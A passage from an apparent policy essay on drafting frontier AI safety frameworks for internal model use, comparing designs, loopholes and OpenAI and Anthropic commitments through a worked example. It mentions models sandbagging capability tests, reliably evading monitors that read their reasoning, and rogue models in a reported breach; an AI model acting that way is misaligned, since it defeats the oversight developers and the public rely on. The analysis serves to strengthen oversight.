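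Those steps are evidence about the company's intentions, and the delay cost it revenue. They are less relevant to internal use, because staff kept using the models during the delay. Flexibility is a good reason not to write a particular monitor or test score into a legal document, since either may be out of date within months. It is a much weaker reason to leave out a requirement that someone review a model before wide internal use, because that requirement would make sense whatever the tests were.

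A company also has a reason to put few firm promises in its legal document. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. The same promise in a voluntary policy carries less legal risk, although the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Lawyers at any company with two documents will therefore tend to move firm promises out of the enforceable one.

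Other developers organize their frameworks differently. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework starts from compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework can cover agents deployed only internally. The framework document hosted by METR includes internal use in its scope, but that does not by itself specify what staff have to do.

### What fits in one document

The first problem with a single document is the law's definition of harm. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. A model could pose a risk that the law covers and still fall below every level in a framework written for larger disasters.

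In the extended-level design, the drafter can add a lower level for the legal definition or write a general duty for models below the lowest level. Adding a level requires more testing. A general duty takes less work and also covers risky uses of weak models, which this design otherwise misses. This is less of a problem for a separate tier because its grades depend partly on access, but the drafter still has to check that no use that could cause the smaller harm falls below Grade 1.

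| Duty | Extended-level design | Separate-tier design | Needs a second document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how the developer manages risk from internal use | Add a general duty for models below every level | The tier can serve as the description | No |
| Review safeguards before extensive internal use | Add the same general duty | Make the tier's trigger at least as broad as "extensive" use | No |
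| Use the legal definition of catastrophic risk | Add a lower level or a general duty | Check the lowest grade against the definition | No, but a legal annex may be clearer |
| Send regular summaries to California | Set the schedule and name the author | Same, using the tier's records | Yes |
| Give the EU a Model Report | Reuse the test results for each level | Reuse the tests and the grades of each use | Yes, for each model |
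| Publish a risk report | Must also cover models below every level | Must also cover uses below Grade 1 | Yes |

The last three rows need separate documents under either design because those documents record what happened, while a framework sets requirements. They are easier to write with a separate tier, since someone has already classified each use and recorded its access. Under the extended-level design, the developer would know each model's level but might have to ask every team how it uses the model.

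One assessment can support several of these documents. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it relied on the August risk report in its assessment of the new model and rated alignment risk as "low rather than very low" for the same reason. A framework could provide for this with a general duty such as the following, which is invented and fits either design:

> Every three months, the Chief Safety Officer must assess the risk from all covered internal use, including use of models that fall below every capability level and internal grade. The assessment must use the lowest threshold of harm in any law that applies to the developer. It must list what each model could reach, how much of the model's work was checked by people or monitors, and every incident. The developer must base its legal summaries and its public risk reports on this assessment and explain any difference between them. If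 the assessment finds a risk that no existing safeguard addresses, staff must stop the use that creates it until the Chief Safety Officer approves a new safeguard.

Without the final sentence, the duty would only produce a document. A developer that keeps a separate compliance framework should put this clause there, where it is legally enforceable, and leave its more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy. Its lawyers may resist, but the clause doesn't specify a particular test or monitor, so the company keeps the flexibility that Amodei wants.

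## Checking a draft for unclear duties and loopholes

Drafters can find many of a framework's faults before anyone relies on it by working out, day by day, how the text would apply to an imaginary model. The example below uses the sample clauses and tables from earlier sections, and all its numbers are illustrative.

### One model under both designs

A developer finishes training Model K on day 0. Two hundred researchers let it work in shared code from day 3, and 5,000 agents based on it run around the clock from day 10. The developer releases it on day 45.

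Model K is below Bio Level 3 and Cyber Level 3. It finishes 31 of the 40 software tasks and 12 of the 20 research tasks. Suppose AI R&D Level 2 starts at 16 research tasks, Grade 2 of the internal tier starts at 10, and the developer finishes all its tests by day 3. The table leaves out the training run.

| Day | Extended-level design | Separate-tier design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Test the model against three capability levels | Run the same tests; assign a grade; put the weights under Security Standard 3 |
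| 3 | None | An approved safety case; a monitor on every tool action; a named person who can stop the work; human review of changes to training or monitoring code |
| 10 | None | A new grade and a new approval for the agents, with the same safeguards |
| 45 | None | Nothing new; the internal duties continue |

Under the extended-level design, staff use the model for 42 days before release (45 − 3) without any required safeguard, and none is required for their use after release. The agents run for 35 of those 42 days, for a total of 4.2 million agent-hours (5,000 × 24 × 35).

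The separate tier leaves no such days, but it may delay the work. If the safety case takes a week longer than the tests, the company's 200 researchers lose 1,400 researcher-days with the new model (200 × 7). The real loss is smaller because they can keep using the previous model.

The separate tier also requires more judgements, meaning questions that someone has to answer before work can go on. The extended-level design needs three, one for each capability level. Nobody has to decide whether the researchers' work is a covered use, because no duties apply to a model below every level. The separate tier needs the same three judgements, plus three more on day 3: whether the use is covered, which grade it belongs to, and whether to approve it. Someone has to answer those last three questions again for the agents on day 10, which brings the total to nine.

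If the developer never releases Model K, the extended-level design still has no duties for it on day 180. In the separate tier, the approvals from days 3 and 10 expire after about 90 days, so someone has to renew both before day 180.

A weaker model gives a different result. Suppose it finishes 12 software tasks and 2 research tasks, the monitor catches nearly all its planted sabotage, and it cannot change training or monitoring code. On day 3 the Evaluation Team records that the researchers' use falls below Grade 1. On day 10 the agents start running for 840,000 agent-hours a week (5,000 × 24 × 7), far above Grade 1's limit of 10,000, so from then on the team needs a monitor and an approval.

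| Case | Days without required safeguards: extended-level | Days without required safeguards: separate tier | Judgements: extended-level | Judgements: separate tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K, up to release on day 45 | 42 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Model K never released, up to day 180 | 177 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Weaker model, up to release on day 45 | 42 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The example favours the separate tier because Model K's scores fall between two thresholds. If AI R&D Level 2 also started at 10 research tasks, the extended-level design would require a monitor and written approval from day 3.

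The extended-level design works better for models with other scores. For example, a model might be able to break into well-defended systems but finish only 15 of the software tasks. Cyber Level 3 would bar it from production systems and require a monitor for every agent session. Under the separate tier, a small team's use of it could fall below Grade 1 and require no monitor. A drafter should therefore check how a draft would treat several models, including at least one that the design seems likely to handle badly.

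### Whether three readers give the same answer

The table above relies on everyone reading the clauses the same way. To check this, a drafter can give the text and Model K's timetable to an engineer, an approver and someone outside the company, who each separately write down which duties apply on which day. Where their answers differ, the drafter needs to rewrite the sentence they read differently.

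Suppose a draft requires a monitor for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model like this one. The outsider might say the duty starts on day 3, because 200 researchers seems like a lot. The approver might say day 10, because of the agents. An engineer whose own project uses 40 of the agents might think the duty never starts. If the draft said "covered internal use" instead, all three should answer day 3, because the model can reach shared code.

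Readers have disagreed over OpenAI's actual text in much the same way. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports on the February release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the misalignment safeguards required by its framework. OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, which the company had not found in this one. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it didn't look ambiguous to him.

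The layout of the safeguard table explains the disagreement. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy in the risk column but not in the safeguards column. The company's reading has some support, because only the passage on autonomy explains, within that row, why a model good at hacking needs safeguards against misalignment. But an engineer who looks up her duties in the safeguards column would never see the autonomy condition. Drafters can avoid this by putting every condition in the same cell as the duty it limits.

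Staff also have to be able to measure whether a condition is met. OpenAI told Nolan that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project doubted the result because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the safety report it published with the model, and the Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. If an interpretation removes a duty, a framework could limit it to models that staff start using after the company publishes the interpretation. However, a simple drafting mistake could then delay a harmless model until the company corrects the text.

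The same clause came up again after the Hugging Face breach, along with the definition of Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models involved had reached that threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt further development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that they had on a plain reading. But he pointed out that the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach may not have been serious enough.

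The threshold's other condition, a new kind of attack on a hardened target, doesn't mention severity. Whether the breach met this condition depends on what counts as "novel" and "hardened". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, which implies it had not given that rating to either model in the breach.

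A drafter could make such a threshold clearer by adding one example that meets it and one that falls just short. The examples would need replacing regularly, and people would argue about how closely a new case resembles them. That is still better than arguing about what "many" and "novel" mean without any examples.

Companies usually name a person or group to settle unclear cases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means. This gives the company a single answer, but outsiders can't predict it unless the company publishes its past decisions. A short public log with confidential details removed would be enough.

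Outside reviewers also need the current text of a policy. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI allows itself 30 days after a material update to publish the changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. In that time, a reviewer could be checking the company against rules it no longer follows. The same framework applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. An engineer can't tell from that phrase whether her project is covered.

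Even a clear rule is hard to check without the facts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, considers the new version an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The outside reader in the test has Model K's timetable, but a real one would have to get it from the company.

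The sample clauses in earlier sections fail this test in several places. The AI R&D clause requires approval of "the use", and an engineer could reasonably think that the approval from day 3 also covers the agents on day 10. The tier requires Grade 2 teams to meet "the Grade 1 duties", which may or may not include the Head of Security's approval. If they do, Model K needs 11 judgements instead of nine. The tier also refers to "code that trains or monitors models", and two people might disagree about whether this covers a shared library that the training code uses. A list of the relevant code would settle that, but someone would have to update it whenever the code changes.

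The separate tier does worse on this test overall because it contains more phrases that readers can disagree about. A draft that extends the existing levels can do just as badly if its drafter adds conditions and exceptions to each row.

### Keeping use just below a limit

A team may understand a rule and still avoid it. Grade 1 starts above 10,000 agent-hours a week, so a team can run 59 agents around the clock and stay below it (59 × 24 × 7 = 9,912). Two teams can each do this with the same model. A team can also run 206 agents around the clock for the last two days of one week and the first two days of the next, which uses 19,776 agent-hours in four days but only 9,888 in each week.

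Keeping a deployment small is a more serious loophole in an extended-level row that relies on the words "large-scale", because only the size of the deployment triggers the internal duty there. In the sample tier, a strong model gets its grade from its test scores, so only teams with weak models can avoid the duty by staying small.

The fix is to add up the agent-hours of every team that uses the model, over any seven consecutive days. The developer needs a central meter for this. Because one team's experiment may bring another team's work under stricter rules, teams will also want to know in advance how much of the limit is left.

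### Calling practical work research

OpenAI's November post defines research by where the model runs (in a sandbox) and internal deployment by what the work is for (practical tasks), so the same work can fit both. For example, Model K's agents in a sandbox might write training code for the next model, which a researcher might then copy out. This could count as research because the agents stay in the sandbox, and as internal deployment because the company uses their code.

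A separate tier is more vulnerable to relabeling if it begins at "internal deployment", because a team that calls its work research escapes every duty in the tier. In a framework that adds an internal-use requirement to an existing safety level, the same label removes only that requirement, and the developer still has to protect the weights.

Defining covered use by access, unsupervised time and agent-hours, as suggested earlier, makes the label irrelevant. But that definition still misses a small, sealed run of short tasks whose output ends up in the company's code. To cover that, the framework could require a person to review anything a model wrote in a sandbox before staff move it into shared code. If researchers move 400 changes a week and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing takes 100 hours a week, the working time of two and a half people. Reviewers with that workload may start approving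 changes after a glance, so a drafter might limit the rule to code used for training and monitoring.

### Delaying the capability finding

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can ask for more research, and the framework sets no deadline for that research. If the duties apply only once the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff can use the model without meeting those duties until the group decides.

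This is a bigger problem for the extended-level design. Its duties apply only after a finding, so a team that wants to use the model benefits from delay. The sample tier reverses that incentive, because nobody may begin a covered use until the Evaluation Team has assigned a grade.

A drafter can get the same effect in either design with a provisional finding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains a good precedent. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule the rating out. The model was the first to reach the set scores on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The tests measure skill at solving competition hacking problems, exploiting known types of flaw in web applications, and carrying out complete attacks on a simulated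 network.

OpenAI acted just as early with Astra, whose rating was still preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In both cases this was the company's own choice. An earlier sample clause would make it a rule for AI R&D Level 2, and this invented version extends it to every level:

> A model that reaches the set score on the preliminary tests for a level counts as having reached that level until the Evaluation Team publishes a finding that it has not.

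False alarms waste compute. At OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20%, monitoring Model K's 5,000 agents would take as much compute as running another 1,000. If the final finding takes 25 days, as it did for Astra, and shows that the model never needed the monitor, the developer will have used the equivalent of 600,000 agent-hours (1,000 × 24 × 25) unnecessarily. That is a lot of compute, but the developer can reduce it by finishing the tests sooner, which the rule is meant to encourage.

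A team can also avoid a new finding by using a variant of a model that already has a favourable finding. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model below its High capability level (trains it further for a particular purpose), it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

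The exemption avoids a lot of repeated testing, and most fine-tuned models probably differ little from the original. But researchers may fine-tune a model on the company's own code, which could make it better at the work that internal-use rules cover. Both designs have this weakness. The developer could run the preliminary tests on every variant that gets access to tools, if the tests are automatic and take few enough resources to run dozens of times a month.

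### Picking the more lenient rating

Under the separate-tier design, Model K is below every capability level but in Grade 2. A team that looks only at the levels will conclude that it can start work. This loophole mainly affects the separate-tier design, which gives teams more ratings to choose from for each model.

OpenAI's two frameworks can cause the same problem even without an internal tier. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a model in Tier 2 for loss of control works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. The same model might be below High in every category of the Preparedness Framework, which has no threshold for avoiding detection.

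The rule above, that the stricter requirement applies, doesn't help a team that never sees the other rating. The developer could keep one register entry per model, listing every rating and the combined duties, and give staff access to the model only through the register. One office would then have to update every affected entry whenever either document changed, and its mistakes would reach every team at once.

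Teams can also choose how to describe their work, so a team that is refused approval for "agents that edit the monitor" might ask again for "agents that fix bugs in shared tools". The register should therefore keep refused requests and show them to the next approver. This takes almost no effort, though some teams will respond by asking informally before they put anything in writing.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

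A competitor clause lets a developer change its safeguards because of what another developer does. To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other company has a High or Critical model without comparable protection, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other company.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Goldman and Kahn quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. OpenAI's conditions partly address this criticism, since the company may not lower its safeguards to its competitor's level. But under these conditions, the least careful developer still determines how far the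 others may lower theirs.

The conditions are much harder to apply to internal use. Outsiders can roughly gauge how well a competitor's public product refuses dangerous requests, but they rarely see how a company monitors its own agents. OpenAI would find it very hard to confirm that a competitor's internal monitoring was weak, or to show that its own was better. The wording still covers internal safeguards, because it applies to everything OpenAI requires "in that capability area". In cybersecurity, that includes the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

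In Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, competitors' conduct adds duties. Two of the commitments concern models above its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. Under a third commitment, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

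These commitments leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot say that all its competitors are safe, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to. One careless competitor can therefore remove a duty under Anthropic's approach as well as OpenAI's.

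Competitor clauses affect the extended-level design more, because a change to one row can lower its external and internal safeguards together. A separate tier is safer as long as the clause doesn't apply to the whole framework. This invented wording would protect either design:

> Another developer's conduct may reduce only the duties that apply to external deployment. A reduction ends after 90 days unless the Chief Safety Officer confirms in writing that the reasons for it still hold.

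The drawback is that using internal safeguards puts a careful developer at a disadvantage to a competitor that skips them. With the compute the careful developer needs to run 5,000 monitored agents, the competitor could run 6,000 unmonitored ones.

Common standards would reduce that disadvantage. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared capability thresholds. A developer could pass each threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The proposal doesn't bind anyone yet, so a drafter still has to decide what in the framework may change in response to a competitor's conduct.

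### Sharing the tests but not the trigger

Several of these repairs point towards a combined design, which uses one set of tests for everything but gives internal use its own trigger and duties. The rules might read as follows. The text is invented, and its numbers are placeholders:

> 1. The Evaluation Team must test each model once, and again after any further training. The results determine both the model's capability levels and the duties that apply to its use under this section.
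> 2. Before any covered internal use, staff must put the weights under at least Security Standard 2, set up a monitor on every action the model takes with tools, and name a person who can stop the work. The Head of Security must approve the use.
> 3. If the model finishes at least 10 of the 20 research tasks, staff must put the weights under Security Standard 3. In that case, or if the model can change any code on the Protected Code List, the Chief Safety Officer must approve a safety case, and this replaces the Head of Security's approval. A person must review every change the model makes to code on the list.
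> 4. Staff need a new approval before they give the model new access or exceed the weekly agent-hours in the current approval. Approvals end after three months.
> 5. Staff may use a model before its test results are ready only if they meet every duty in this section.
> 6. Another developer's conduct cannot reduce these duties. Stricter duties in other sections also apply.

Model K needs seven judgements under these rules: three capability findings, plus a coverage decision and an approval on each of days 3 and 10. That is two fewer than in the separate tier, because nobody assigns a grade. The unreleased version needs nine by day 180, and the weaker model needs seven. In all three cases, safeguards are in place on every day of covered use.

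The combined design resembles OpenAI's August monitoring rule, which depends on both a model's capability and its use of tools. The framework document hosted by METR takes a similar approach to reporting, placing a section on internal-use risk reports in its chapter on model reports.

Covering the weaker model from day 3 means the Head of Security has to approve a lot of ordinary work. Class approvals would help, but each class needs a description, and a team can interpret it too broadly. A model's capability levels and internal duties also depend on the same tests, so a model that deliberately does badly on them (sandbagging) lowers both at once. OpenAI suggests responding to sandbagging by finding a better way to draw out the model's abilities, or by using a conservative upper estimate of its true score. The combined design also limits the damage by requiring a monitor for every covered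 use, whatever the model scored.

### A checklist for a draft

METR's comparison of safety policies covers features such as when developers test their models, when they halt work, and who holds them to account. The questions below cover the same features for internal AI use, and the answer to each is "yes" for a good draft.

| Question | Combined design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can an engineer tell from the text which duties apply to her work tomorrow? | Mostly | She can check access and agent-hours, but only if the Protected Code List is up to date |
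| Does every safeguard have to be in place before the use it covers? | Yes | Clauses 2 and 3 require approval first |
| Do the duties apply to a model that nobody plans to release? | Yes | No clause depends on release |
| Do they apply to a weak model with wide access or many agents? | Yes | The trigger is covered use |
| Does an untested model have at least as many duties as a tested one? | Yes | Clause 5 |
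| Do the duties stay the same if a team renames its work? | Mostly | A small sealed run can still produce code that staff copy out |
| If two ratings disagree, does the text settle which duties apply? | Yes | Clause 6 applies both |
| Do internal safeguards stay in force whatever competitors do? | Yes | Clause 6 |
| Can someone outside the company check afterwards what happened? | No | The text requires approvals but no published record |
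| Can the approvers give each request proper attention? | Uncertain | This depends on how many covered uses the company has |

Adding the reporting duty from the previous section would easily fix the "no". The last question can't be answered from the text alone, but a company could answer it by applying the draft to its last month of internal work and counting the requests. If the Head of Security would have received 300 and can examine 10 a day, reviewing that month's requests would take 30 working days, and the draft needs broader class approvals or more approvers before it takes effect.
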